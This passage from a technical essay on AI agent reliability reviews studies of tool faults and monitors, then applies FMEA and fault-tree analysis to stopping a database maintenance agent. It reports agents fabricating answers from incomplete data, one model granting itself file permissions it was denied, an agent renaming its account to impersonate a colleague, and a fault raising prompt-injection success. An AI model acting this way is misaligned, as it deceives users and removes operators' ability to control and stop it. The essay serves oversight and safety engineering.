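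Recovery here means that the agent left the test environment in the same state as in a run without a fault. Even two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task agreed only 63.3% of the time. Only a missing tool clearly lowered recovery below that baseline, to 39.9%. When a tool returned a wrong value without an error, recovery hardly changed, at 60.4%. This doesn't show that wrong values are harmless, because an agent that only reads a wrong value and reports it leaves the environment unchanged. The maintenance agent acts on the values it reads, so a wrong value could also lead it to take a wrong action.

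Agents also seem poor at telling a lasting fault from a passing one. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) studied tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. The study classified the failures reported in 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 open-source projects, then injected faults in the same proportions. Ninety-one per cent of the injected faults were permanent. Because users rarely report faults that go away, the paper treats this mix as a stress test, not a picture of normal operation.

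The experiments covered 25 tasks, run on two of OpenAI's open-weight models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, in three harnesses. In the reasoning text examined, which came from the larger model in one harness, the model never recognized that a fault was permanent. It typically guessed that a parameter in its call was wrong and tried a small variation. One agent used up its turns this way after writing "We have only three tools all denied previously". The longest run was 12 consecutive calls to the same failing tool.

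Iannillo and colleagues counted what agents did after each of 1,302 failed calls. Agents tried the same tool again 21% of the time, switched to another 57% of the time and stopped using tools 22% of the time. These results are more mixed than the paper's conclusion that agents universally treat failures as temporary. Switching is a reasonable response to a tool that is permanently broken. Only 9 of the 1,905 faults in the experiment were temporary, so it can't show whether agents respond differently to temporary and permanent faults.

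The harness strongly affected how agents responded to a failure. One of the three harnesses prompts the model for a new list of tool calls every round, and its agents switched tools after 68% of failures. The other two stop when the model writes a message without a tool call, and their agents gave up on tools after 44% and 49% of failures. An operator can therefore partly change this behaviour by changing the harness, without changing the model.

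The main result, a fall in the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, is weaker evidence about the agents' behaviour than it might seem. Once the injector had drawn a permanent fault, it applied that fault to every later call, whichever tool the agent chose, so switching tools could not help. The judge also gave zero to an agent that told the user the map search was unavailable and offered another approach, while it gave 9.8 for task fulfilment to an agent that converted units from memory without calling any tool. For anyone concerned with control, the first agent behaved better.

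Repeated calls are more dangerous when the tool changes something. If a database carries out a command but the confirmation gets lost, an agent that tries again may cause the command to run twice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark, UndoBench, in which simple retries after a lost confirmation duplicated the effect in 53% of trials.

An agent can recover from a fault in a way that weakens the operator's control. The file permissions in Kaynar and colleagues' test system are real, so an agent can change them unless it is blocked from doing so, as it was in the main experiment. When the researchers removed the block, DeepSeek's rate of correct recovery from a denied permission rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while the smallest Llama reached only 4.2%. They score this as successful repair, which is fair in a test where the denial was an injected fault.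 But the same error message appears when an operator has deliberately denied access. An agent that then granted itself access would still score as successful on this measure, even though it had removed the operator's authority over its tools. Anyone using recovery rate as a safety score should first check what the agent was allowed to do to recover.

### Larger models and more reasoning

Evidence is mixed on whether these weaknesses shrink as models get larger. Iannillo and colleagues found no sign that their larger model withstood faults better. It kept no greater share of its fault-free score than the smaller one, and it finished 91.1% of tasks under faults, against 95.6% for the smaller one. However, the uncertainty is wide enough that the larger model could be moderately better or moderately worse at withstanding faults, and both models come from one family. The paper's subtitle, "Scale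 Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance", is therefore a little too firm. In Kaynar and colleagues' experiment, the larger Llama model recovered more often than the smaller one and fabricated less.

The evidence on reasoning seems to conflict. When Kaynar and colleagues prevented their agents from writing out their reasoning before acting, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, and from 38% to 52% after incomplete results. Kraishan found that reasoning models detected faults 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same family. The reasoning models changed their next action 10.4 points more often and recovered about equally often.

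Both results could be right because the comparisons differ. Kaynar and colleagues took reasoning away from the same models, while Kraishan compared models that had been trained differently. Kraishan also judged whether an agent had noticed a problem by what it wrote afterwards, so a reasoning model that noticed the problem and worked around it without mentioning it would count as not having noticed. That would also fit with the reasoning models' more frequent changes of plan. Either way, an operator shouldn't assume that a model sold for its reasoning will be more cautious when a tool breaks.

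All of these agents ran on small or mid-range models. Kaynar and colleagues used stronger models for the monitor and judge than for any of the agents they tested. The best models of late 2026 may well notice incomplete results more often. They may also be better at what DeepSeek did with the file permissions, so more capable agents could score higher on recovery and also be harder to limit.

### A monitor that checks the answer

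Kaynar and colleagues also tested a remedy, a monitor that combines a stronger language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with ordinary code. Once an error has appeared in a run, the model reviews every further step and can add a correction to the agent's next input, at most five times. When the agent submits its answer, the monitor goes through these checks:

- Code recomputes any sum, average or count from the rows the agent retrieved.
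- Code looks for the answer's main values in the tool outputs and objects if none of them is there.
- If the answer contains no value that code can check, the monitor asks the agent to restate it.
- The language model then checks only whether the answer addresses the question that the task asked.

An objection doesn't block the agent, which can revise its answer once. The objections rely on code because of experience with an early version that asked the language model whether the answer was made up. Of that version's 118 objections, 39 were to correct answers and 46 were to wrong ones.

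With the full monitor, fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs and correct recovery rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. Without the language model's final check, fabrication was 13.4% and correct recovery was 54.7%. The monitor reduced fabrication for all four models, but Claude Haiku's correct recovery rate fell by 5.7 percentage points. The recomputation misread some tasks and rejected some correct answers, so fixing it might improve the monitor's overall results somewhat.

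The monitor reduced fabrication least after incomplete results, the fault that caused the most fabrication. The fabrication rate fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and with the code checks alone it was 40.7%, slightly worse than with no monitor. An incomplete result produces no error, so the monitor never acted in 224 of those 324 runs. The code checks compare the answer with the data the agent received, so a total calculated from only half the rows still passes.

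The same check would pass the maintenance agent's deletion, because every reservation the agent deletes is missing from the list. Only a figure from outside the faulty tool, such as the database's row count, would expose the mistake.

Written instructions don't fill this gap either. Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report unavailable data and never to invent a value. Fabrication after a denied permission dropped from 15% to 6%, but after an incomplete result it went from 38% to 40%. An agent that doesn't detect that data is missing won't apply the instruction. Kraishan told agents to check after every call whether the result was what they expected. Detection of wrong values that came with no error signal barely changed, going from 60.6% to 59.6%, although this test covered only two models from one family.

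### Errors that stay in the agent's state

A fault can also arise inside the model. Bits, the 0s and 1s that store data, occasionally flip in the memory of the processors that run it. Error correction in modern processors repairs one flipped bit but cannot always repair two together. Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) imitated this in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* by flipping two bits in one of a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The tools and the harness had no faults. The damaged weight remained in place for the whole run, so the model used it at every later step.

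One study covered 6,814 executions on three models with 27 to 30 billion parameters, including more than 4,300 with a damaged weight. The average loss in accuracy was modest. On a smart-home test, for example, one model's accuracy fell from 75.6% to 71.4%. Some damaged models repeated a single token until they reached the output limit, and no agent recovered from that. When the damage led to malformed tool calls, agents still completed the task in 3.3% to 25.9% of the affected runs, depending on the model. They noticed that the intended change hadn't happened, or compared the call with the tool's specification, and then corrected the call.

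These failures are easy to notice, but in other runs the agent stayed fluent and issued valid commands that were wrong, such as one containing an incorrect number or one making an unjustified update to a transaction. Rubey and colleagues give examples but don't report how often this happened.

They also replayed one fault that had made an agent obey malicious instructions hidden in its data. The fault raised the success rate of such attacks from 31% to 43% across the whole test, and from 57% to 92% in tasks that used a workplace chat system. The agent still completed its normal tasks about as often as before, so it would have passed an ordinary acceptance test. The researchers chose this fault because it had already caused trouble, so the result shows that such damage is possible, but not that it is common. Averaged over random faults, the attack success rate changed by less than two percentage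 points.

A single damaged model weight can affect every attempt at a task, because the same faulty number is used when the agent tries again, reviews its own work or asks a monitor that runs on the same copy of the model. This makes the agent's review and the monitor's answer less reliable as second opinions than they appear.

The context can carry an error forward in much the same way even when the hardware works properly. Wang and colleagues traced this in 95 failed runs from public collections, in which several agents worked together on questions or programming tasks. They used a language model to find the earliest fault that led to each failure and follow it to the end of the run. No human repeated the tracing. People had already labelled the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and the model's starting point was within one step of theirs in 59% of those. The results are therefore best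 read as rough proportions.

Faults entered early, typically 18% of the way through the run in the larger of the two collections, and the wrong output appeared much later. Only 7 of the 95 faults began at the interface with a tool. In 40, an agent made a wrong decision despite having enough information, and in 25 it asserted something it had never observed. The error usually became part of a plan or a list of facts, then passed to another agent in a message and finally led to an action.

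In 68 runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure, but agents acted on that evidence in only 7. Often no agent mentioned it. In one run, a checking agent noted that some gym distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

An agent, a tool or a checker flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs. Agents responded in 34 runs, usually by making a new plan or trying again, but no response fully removed the wrong information. New plans typically changed the next action but kept the belief behind the failed one, so the agents repeated the same loop in a different form. This helps explain why noticing a fault did so little for recovery in Kraishan's experiment.

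Wang and colleagues found no successful corrections partly because they studied only failed runs. If somebody had removed the bad information in time, the run would probably have succeeded and been left out of the sample. The finding therefore helps explain how corrections fail, but it can't be used to estimate how often they fail.

The annotating model classified 35 of the 95 runs as ones where restoring the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop, so the restored agent would have repeated it. The maintenance agent could likewise repeat its deletion after a database restore if the short list was still in its context.

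The harness can also fail. In 26 of 58 runs in one of the collections, a content filter at the model's provider crashed the agent in charge. In 25 of these, the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. The people who labelled the runs blamed some other agent in 21 of them. A plain text search found this pattern, so the finding doesn't depend on the annotating model.

Restoring an agent's earlier state does not undo its changes to other systems. Wang and colleagues describe a test in a simulated company where an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited for the remaining 81 turns. Restoring an earlier copy of the agent's context would not have changed the account name back.

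Such effects are almost absent from the 95 failed runs, and in 92 of those runs no action touched a shared or outside system. No one in the five studies tried to stop an agent. The researchers scored answers, final states and records from test systems, where a failed run has no real consequences. Their results give a designer rough rates for the early part of an accident, in which an agent accepts a bad result and carries it forward. There are no comparable rates for how often an operator's stop order then fails.

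## Listing and ranking single faults with failure mode and effects analysis

A company that wants to put an agent into service has to decide which of the agent's faults to repair first, without waiting for researchers to measure how often stop orders fail. *Failure mode and effects analysis*, or FMEA, is a procedure for making that decision. A team lists the parts of the system, works out how each could fail and what the consequences would be, and ranks the failures. *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022) dates the method to 1949 and traces it to a US military standard. Ford brought it into car manufacturing in the 1970s, and hospitals now use it too.

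IEC 60812:2018 is the international standard for the method. Its British edition, BSI's *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018), defines a failure mode as the "manner in which failure occurs". The standard covers hardware, software, processes, human action and the interfaces between them, so both an agent and its operator fall within its scope. It is generic and gives no specific guidance on safety, so anyone who uses it to study loss of control has to add that concern to the worksheet.

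### The procedure

The team starts by setting the boundary of the analysis. For the maintenance agent, this should include the model, the harness, the tools, the database, the backups, the identity service, the console and the operator. If the boundary included only the model and the harness, the team would overlook what happens when the identity service goes down, although both ways of stopping the agent depend on it. The team also chooses the scenarios at this stage, such as a night with one operator on call, and agrees how to decide which failure modes need treatment. It should agree on this before anyone scores the failure modes, so that it can't set the threshold just above a fault it would rather not repair.

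The next step is to draw the parts, with an arrow from each part to everything it depends on. For an agent, the most important arrows to check are those to credentials, shared storage and the channel that carries the stop command. A drawing of PocketOS's system would have shown an arrow from its backups to the volume that held its database.

The team then writes down what each part must do and how well. "Stop the agent" is too vague, whereas "halt the harness within ten seconds of a stop command, whatever the agent is doing" (an illustrative figure) makes it clear that a stop command stuck in a queue is a failure. Some functions involve preventing something. An analyst who listed only "deliver software" for the package service in OpenAI's tests would have missed its fault, which shows up only if the list also includes "keep each agent's activity separate".

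The team identifies failure modes by asking how each function could go wrong. The part might do nothing, act late, do only some of the job, do it twice, or return a false result that looks right. The team then traces each failure mode to its local effect, on the next part, and its final effect, at the boundary of the system. When the query tool cuts off a result, for example, the local effect is an incomplete list in the context and the final effect is a traveller without a seat. Barsalou notes that the same event can be a cause, a mode or an effect, depending on where in the chain one looks. Similarly, in Avižienis and colleagues' account, one part's failure is the next part's fault. A team that doesn't settle on one level of analysis will record the same chain several times.

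For every failure mode, the sheet also includes what would currently detect it. (The standard puts this step before the effects, but the order makes little practical difference.) The entry should include how soon somebody would know about the fault and whether that leaves time to prevent serious harm, so "the monitor" isn't enough. In a car factory, an inspection is useful if it catches the defect before the car leaves the plant, but an agent may act seconds after the fault.

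An agent's sheet should also have a column for what people lose authority over: tools, recovery or shutdown. The team then ranks the rows. It gives each row that needs treatment a change, a person responsible and a date, and scores the row again once the change is in place. Barsalou points out that better prevention or detection doesn't change the severity of an effect. Only a design in which the effect can't happen lowers it. For example, an alarm on the identity service would tell the operator sooner that she was locked out, but she would still be locked out.

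### Published lists of failure modes

A team can check its own list of failure modes against published ones, such as the taxonomy for AI agents that Microsoft released in April 2025. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, catalogued the failures it had seen. Other groups at Microsoft vetted the list, and the team interviewed outside developers of agents. The taxonomy separates security failures, in which a system loses confidentiality, availability or integrity, from safety failures, which often harm users or society. It also separates failures unique to agents, such as those in the messages between them, from older ones, such as hallucination, that become more likely or more harmful in an agent.

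Microsoft's worked example is memory poisoning. An attacker plants an instruction in the agent's memory, and the agent later recalls it and carries it out. The countermeasures include external validation of every memory update and limits on which components can access the memory. This example suggests a row in the maintenance agent's analysis for anything the agent carries over from one task to the next, such as notes on which tables are safe to clear.

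Microsoft recommends using the taxonomy during design, alongside the usual threat analysis. It is a good starting list, but it can't replace the drawing. The team can use "hallucination" as a row only after working out which part receives the false statement and what that part does with it. The example also involves an attacker, whereas none of the maintenance agent's problems so far has required one.

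Narrower lists come closer to the level of detail in a worksheet. *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (2025) covers only the step in which the model fills in the parameters of a tool call. The study altered the tool's documentation, the user's request and the tool's output separately to see which failures each change produced. Invented parameter names came mainly from the model, and problems in these inputs usually didn't make them worse. Better documentation is therefore unlikely to fix this failure.

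*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists twelve failure modes and gives each a severity rating. Copying these ratings into a team's own sheet would be a mistake. Syed and colleagues call them "author-assigned illustrative assessments" and say that nobody has validated them as risk scores. Five of the modes are rated critical and seven high, so the ratings hardly distinguish the modes. The ratings also take into account how easily people could detect the failure before it does harm, so a team that used them for severity and then scored detection separately would count detection twice. None of the twelve modes is a stop command that fails or a backup that won't restore, so a team that worked only from this list could miss two of the three kinds of authority.

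### A worksheet for the maintenance agent

Sheets can run to hundreds of rows, according to Barsalou. Six are enough to show how the ranking works. One covers the travel company's *watchdog*, a small program that halts the harness if a task lasts more than an hour. The team scores each row from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection, with 10 the worst, and multiplies the three scores to get a *risk priority number* (RPN). All the scores are illustrative.

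| Failure mode | Final effect | What might detect it | Authority lost | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query tool truncates a result and the agent takes it as complete | Agent deletes paid reservations | A customer's complaint | Recovery, after seven nights | 5 | 8 | 8 | 320 |
| Compaction drops the rule to ask before restoring a backup | An old backup replaces current bookings | An operator reading the log | Tools | 8 | 5 | 7 | 280 |
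| Stop command waits behind a running task | Agent completes a harmful task before it stops | Nothing until someone gives a stop command | Shutdown | 10 | 3 | 8 | 240 |
| Credential permits more than the job needs | Agent shuts down the identity service, and both stop routes fail | A review of permissions | Tools and shutdown | 10 | 4 | 6 | 240 |
| Watchdog dies silently | A runaway task continues all night | A manual check, if anyone makes one | Shutdown | 10 | 2 | 9 | 180 |
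| Agent repeats a timed-out backup command that had succeeded | The extra copy overwrites the oldest backup a day early | Two backups for the same night | Recovery, in part | 4 | 8 | 5 | 160 |

The truncated result has the highest RPN, above all three faults that can take away people's ability to stop the agent. If the company had time for only two repairs and chose them by RPN, it would fix the truncated result and the compaction problem and leave those three faults in place.

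The truncated result deserves attention, and its severity score of 5 may be too low. That score fits if somebody notices the missing reservations within a week, while a good backup still exists. After that, the company can't recover the reservations, and a severity of 9 might be fairer, which would raise the RPN to 576. A careful team would split the row into two, one for each outcome.

### Why the product misleads

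The scores are *ordinal*, meaning that they only put things in order. A severity of 10 is worse than a 5, but the scale doesn't establish how much worse. *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* (Wheeler, 2011) compares the scores with temperatures in Celsius. Celsius has equal steps, so adding ten degrees to sixty makes sense, but its zero is arbitrary, so dividing sixty degrees by eighty doesn't. Multiplication requires equal steps and a true zero, and an ordinal scale has neither.

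Multiplying the scores in the worksheet counts a stop command that doesn't work as exactly twice as bad as the loss of 1,800 reservations, because their severity scores are 10 and 5, but nobody on the team has claimed that it is. With the other scores unchanged, the stop command should rank first if it is more than 2⅔ times as bad. If the team had labelled the top of its severity scale 14 instead of 10, the order of the labels would be the same, but the stop command's RPN would be 14 × 3 × 8 = 336, ahead of the truncated result's 320.

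Occurrence scores have the same defect, which can shift the ranking in the opposite direction. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, studied hospital teams that used an uneven scale, on which 5 meant one occurrence every six months, 8 meant one a month and 9 meant one every three or four days. The three steps from 5 to 8 multiply the frequency by six, while the single step from 8 to 9 multiplies it by about eight. If the travel company's scale is similarly uneven, the truncated result could be far more than 2⅔ times as frequent as the stuck stop command, and it might deserve first place by expected harm after all. The RPN order may therefore be right, but the scores don't contain enough information to tell.

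Shebl and colleagues cite other problems with the arithmetic from *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization*, an earlier critique by Bowles. The numbers run from 1 to 1,000, but only 120 of them can occur. No multiple of 11 is possible, and the second-highest value is 900. The values 60, 72 and 120 can each come from 24 different combinations of scores. A one-point change in a score also affects some rows much more than others. In the worksheet, one point of severity changes the number by 64 in the truncated-result row and by 24 in the stop-command row, so a small disagreement about the reservations moves the ranking much more than the same disagreement about the stop.

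Wheeler calls the use of these numbers "an exercise in absurdity", which is a bit strong. One reader replied beneath his column that the argument over scoring distracts from the real purpose, which is to think carefully about what could go wrong and what to do about it. A team that fills in the effects and detection columns honestly will have learned most of what it can from the method before it multiplies anything. But managers with a limited budget look at the last column, so its order affects how they spend that budget.

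### Severity first and Action Priority

BSI's text of the standard allows ranking faults by severity alone or by severity combined with other measures, so it doesn't require multiplying the severity, occurrence and detection scores. Wheeler proposes sorting faults by severity, breaking ties by occurrence, and breaking any remaining ties by detection. The scores are ordinal, and this method uses only their order.

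Another alternative comes from car manufacturing. American and German carmakers used to require different forms of FMEA, so some suppliers had to do the analysis twice. In 2019 the two industry associations, AIAG and VDA, published a joint handbook that replaced the RPN with an *Action Priority* of High, Medium or Low, as VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023) explains. The team looks up its three scores in a table that gives the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. SAE International (2021) has since added the method to its own vehicle standard.

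| Failure mode | Rank by RPN | Rank by severity first | Action Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated result | 1 | 5 | High |
| Compaction drops the rule | 2 | 4 | High |
| Stop command waits | 3 (tied) | 2 | High |
| Over-broad credential | 3 (tied) | 1 | High |
| Watchdog dies silently | 5 | 3 | High |
| Repeated backup command | 6 | 6 | High |

Sorting by severity first brings the three threats to shutdown to the top. However, a single point of severity then outweighs any difference in frequency. Another of Wheeler's readers asked whether a problem scored 8, 1 and 1 should outrank one scored 7, 9 and 9, and it's hard to argue that it should. Sorting this way also gives teams an incentive to score their favourite problem a 10 for severity.

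Action Priority avoids some of the worst results of multiplying scores. Barsalou gives the example of two problems with an RPN of 120. One could endanger life but is easy to detect (severity 10, occurrence 6, detection 2), and it is rated High. The other is almost unnoticeable to the customer but very hard to detect (2, 6 and 10), and it is rated Low. All six rows for the maintenance agent are High, however, so the ratings don't help the company choose between them. A High rating obliges the team either to improve the prevention or detection of the fault or to write down why the present arrangements are good enough, but it isn't meant to measure risk. In Barsalou's simulation of 10,000 combinations of scores, about a third were High, and a sheet that contains only serious faults will have a larger share.

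The table can also give a low priority to a fault that prevents shutdown. In the version that Relyence's *FMEA AP (Action Priority)* reproduces, a fault with severity 10 and occurrence 3 is High if its detection score is 7 or more, Medium at 5 or 6, and Low at 4 or less. The stuck stop command has a detection score of 8. An operator who gives a stop command will surely notice if nothing happens, so someone on the team might argue for a 4. That would make the priority Low, and the company would no longer have to act on the fault, even though noticing it is little use to the operator once she needs the agent to stop. An occurrence score of 1 also makes the priority Low, whatever the other scores are.

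Occurrence is hard to define for a safeguard. Suppose the stop command gets stuck one time in three, but operators use it only twice a year. The failure then happens less than once a year on average and looks rare, although the command is unreliable. The company needs to know the chance that the stop fails when somebody uses it. The handbook has a supplement for parts that monitor a system and respond to faults, with separate rating tables for frequency and monitoring, which Gray (2019) describes in *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook*. The supplement concerns mechatronic systems, which combine mechanical parts with electronics, so a company would have to write its own scales for an agent's watchdog.

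A simple fixed rule would suit an agent better than any of these rankings alone. The team makes a change or writes a justification for every row in which people could lose authority over shutdown, whatever its other scores, and then sorts the remaining rows by severity and occurrence. Carmakers had a similar rule even when they used the RPN. Any failure mode with a severity of 9 or 10 required attention regardless of its RPN (Quality Digest, 2020). Some of the trouble with RPNs therefore came from people ignoring that rule. None of the rankings includes how much work a repair takes. If a row-count check takes an afternoon and a new stop channel takes a month, the company should probably add the check first, as long as it doesn't then put off the stop channel.

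### Where the method goes wrong for agents

Engineers developed FMEA for parts whose ways of failing they knew, such as a valve that sticks open or closed. A language model can output almost anything, so a team may be tempted to write only "model errs". That row is true but useless, because the error could have any effect, nobody can say what would detect it, and the only change a team could base on it is a better model. The row still satisfies the advice, passed on by Barsalou, that a failure mode should contain a noun and a verb. A stricter test is whether an engineer could cause the failure on purpose in a test system. "Model takes a 500-row result as complete" and "model repeats a backup command after a timeout" both pass. If nobody can think how to produce the failure, the row needs splitting into more specific failures.

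Scores are harder to get right, because there is seldom data behind them. Shebl and colleagues studied two hospital teams that had each analysed the use of two antibiotics in their own hospital, and checked the results against 22 incidents that staff had reported over three years. Nine of the incidents were of kinds that neither team had listed, and seven of those were missed doses. The teams expected most of the failures they had listed to recur at least monthly, while the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. The comparison is rough, since 22 incidents are few and hospital staff don't report everything, but the missed doses are a useful warning that an action that never happens is easy to overlook. The equivalents for agents are failures such as a backup that doesn't run or an alert that isn't sent.

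Guesswork can change the ranking. If the team can't decide whether the stop command's occurrence score is 2 or 5, its RPN could be anywhere from 160 to 400, enough to move it from a tie for last place to first. A sheet should therefore show a range wherever the team is unsure, and whether each score comes from a measurement, an incident record or somebody's opinion.

Experiments can replace some of the guesses. Kaynar and colleagues found that their agents often took partial data as complete, which gives some support to the score of 8 for difficulty of detecting a truncated result. A company's own logs would be better evidence, but someone has to sort them. When Kaynar and colleagues had two language models sort the same runs into types of behaviour, the models' agreement was only 0.58, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Their agreement was 0.91 when they compared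 answers with known correct ones. A count of failures is therefore more trustworthy if it is based on something that code or a person can check against the facts, such as the number of rows in the database.

Even a good monitor may detect little in a system that has other faults. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) reports 220 runs of an early-stage auditing agent, with errors planted in some of the documents it was given. The monitors could not distinguish runs with planted errors from clean ones, because defects in the connections between the agent's stages masked the difference. Scoring each monitor by itself would have greatly overstated its ability to detect errors. The study covered only one synthetic system, and most of the researchers work for a company in this field, but it is plausible that teams should repair the connections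 between stages before they score the monitors.

Boston and colleagues also used a form of FMEA to sort the monitors' findings while the agent was running. They replaced FMEA's detection rating with the breadth of a failure's impact and tied each severity level to a response. A catastrophic finding halts automated processing, a critical one goes to a person, and a marginal one goes into a pool for occasional checks. The rules sent 243 findings to people and 10,210 to automated tracking. This saves a lot of effort, but the saving follows directly from the severity labels and would be just as large if they were wrong.

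The last defect is that each row of the sheet follows one fault and assumes that everything else works. FMEA therefore misses failures that take several events together, as Barsalou acknowledges. This makes even the severity score of a safeguard doubtful. If the watchdog dies and nothing else goes wrong, there is no effect, so its severity should be 1. The team gave it a 10 because it was imagining a runaway task on the same night. That was sensible, but the scores don't show the second fault, and another team might have left it out. The stuck stop command is just as hard to score, because a working watchdog would end the task within the hour. An operator with a working stop command can likewise do without the watchdog. The worst case is that both fail on the same night, and no row describes it. To find such combinations, the team has to start from an agent that nobody can stop and work backwards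 to the causes.

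## Working back from a failed stop with fault trees

To build a fault tree, a team chooses one event it wants to prevent and works back to the causes, so it can ignore any failure that couldn't contribute to that event. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), which grew out of a course for staff and contractors of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, teaches this method and calls listing all combinations of failures "a truly Herculean task". A team could instead look for dangerous combinations by adding a row to its FMEA worksheet for every pair of failures, but a sheet of 200 rows would then need another 19,900, nearly all of them for pairs that do no more harm together than apart.

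The resulting diagram is a *fault tree*, and the event it starts from is the *top event*. Vesely and colleagues advise choosing the top event carefully, because a very general one makes the analysis unmanageable and a very specific one makes it too narrow. They start from a failure because people agree on failures more easily than on successes. Engineers may argue over whether a new aircraft that flies high but burns too much fuel is a success, but hardly anyone would dispute that a crash is a failure. The analysts of the Minuteman missile found that only three trees, each for a different kind of unwanted launch or ignition, took them through the whole system.

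For the travel company, "the maintenance agent is still making changes 60 seconds after a stop order" is a better top event than "nobody can stop the agent", because it sets a time limit. The 60 seconds is illustrative, like all the company's numbers. At the 200 deletions a minute assumed earlier, the agent would delete about 200 reservations if stopping it took a minute.

### A tree for the failed stop

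Before drawing anything, the team can see from the 60-second limit that the company effectively has only one stop route, the console. The agent's token can stay valid for up to an hour after revocation, so revocation will almost never stop the agent in time.

Suppose the company repairs this first. The database now fetches a list of revoked tokens from the identity service every ten seconds and checks each new command against it. If the identity service doesn't respond, the database keeps using its last copy of the list. The company also tells the operator to use both routes at once, because she might not have time to try one and wait for the result.

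Each step down the tree splits an event into its causes, and a *gate* shows how they combine. With an AND gate, the event occurs only if all its causes occur. With an OR gate, any one cause is enough. The letters below label the basic events, which the team doesn't split further.

- The agent is still making changes 60 seconds after a stop order (AND)
  - The console stop fails (OR)
    - C1: the stop command waits behind a running task
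    - C2: the console's server is down
    - I: the identity service is down, so the operator can't log in
  - Revocation fails (OR)
    - R1: the database doesn't fetch the new list in time
    - R2: the agent holds another credential that the operator doesn't know about
    - I: the identity service is down, so it can't record the revocation

The tree omits the watchdog from the FMEA worksheet because the watchdog acts only after an hour. The tree still needs a branch for a long deletion that the database has already accepted, which will finish even if both stop routes work. The team should add this branch directly under the top event with an OR gate, since it can cause the top event without any other failure. Vesely and colleagues mark undeveloped events with a diamond, and the calculations below exclude this one.

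To catch mistakes, they also suggest checking that the events under an OR gate are more specific versions of the event above it, not causes that need something else to take effect. Suppose somebody had written "a long task is running" under "the console stop fails". A long task blocks a stop command only if the harness reads stop commands between tasks and not during them. The entry therefore needs an AND gate with both of these events below it. The company could change the second, because when the harness reads stop commands is a design choice.

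### Minimal cut sets

A *cut set* is a group of basic events that together bring about the top event. It is *minimal* if the top event no longer follows when any member is missing. For a small tree, a team can find the minimal cut sets by hand, writing + for OR and × for AND:

top event = (C1 + C2 + I) × (R1 + R2 + I)

Multiplying out the brackets gives nine combinations. One of them is I × I, which is just I, because the same outage doesn't have to happen twice. Four others pair I with another event, and the team can drop them because I is enough without the other event. This leaves

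top event = I + C1×R1 + C1×R2 + C2×R1 + C2×R2.

The fault tree has five minimal cut sets. Only one has a single member, the identity service, which is therefore a *single point of failure*, meaning that its failure alone causes the top event. The other four are pairs of faults that together defeat the stop. In one pair, the stop command waits in a queue while the agent uses a credential that nobody knew it had.

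Larger trees need software. Even for a simple pressure tank, Vesely and colleagues find 5 minimal cut sets with one member and 24 with two. They list the smallest sets first because each extra member usually makes a set much less likely. If every part fails once in 1,000 times, the chance that all the parts in a set fail is one in a thousand for one member, one in a million for two and one in a billion for three. Size is only a rough guide to likelihood, because parts differ in reliability.

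The algebra found the single point of failure because the identity service has the same label in both branches. If different people draw the branches, one might write "login rejected" under the console and another "revocation not saved" under revocation. Software would treat these as separate events and report a pair of faults where there is only one. So the team has to trace each basic event to the part it depends on before trusting the list.

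### The chance that a stop fails

Suppose each route fails on one in 100 stop orders for reasons other than the identity service. The real rate can only be measured with drills. If the two routes fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000.

Vesely and colleagues warn that independence is the best case, and that the true chance for a set with two or more members may be considerably higher. The *beta-factor model* is a simple way to allow for this. It assumes that a share β of each part's failures has a cause that makes all the parts in the group fail at once, while the remaining failures are independent. If each of two routes fails with chance Q, the chance that both fail is

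β × Q + ((1 − β) × Q)².

With β = 0.1 and Q = 0.01, this gives 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.0011. That is eleven times the figure for independent routes, although nine out of ten failures affect only one route.

More than 90% of the new figure comes from the shared causes, so reducing them helps more than adding another stop route. A third route with the same β would reduce the total only from 0.0011 to 0.0010, because the shared causes would disable that route as well. Reducing β from 0.1 to 0.01 would bring the total down to 0.0002. A company that keeps adding similar safeguards therefore soon gets little extra protection from each one.

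The team already knows that the identity service is a shared cause, so it belongs in the tree as its own event. Suppose there is a 0.005 chance that the service is down when the stop order comes and the agent still has a valid token. (In a long outage, the token expires and the agent loses access.) The total chance of a failed stop rises to about 0.006, or roughly one stop order in 160, and the identity service accounts for over 80% of it.

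If the company gives the console its own login, an outage of the identity service disables only revocation. The agent then keeps running only if the console stop also fails.

| Design or assumption | Calculation | Chance that the stop fails |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent routes | 0.01 × 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Allowance for shared causes, β = 0.1 | 0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² | 0.0011 |
| Both routes also need the identity service | 0.005 + 0.0011 | 0.006 |
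| Console has its own login | 0.001 + 0.009 × (0.009 + 0.005) | 0.0011 |

The 0.006 depends on counting the shared outage only once. Adding up each branch first gives each route a failure chance of about 0.015, and multiplying the two gives 0.0002, which is far too low because it treats one outage as two unrelated ones.

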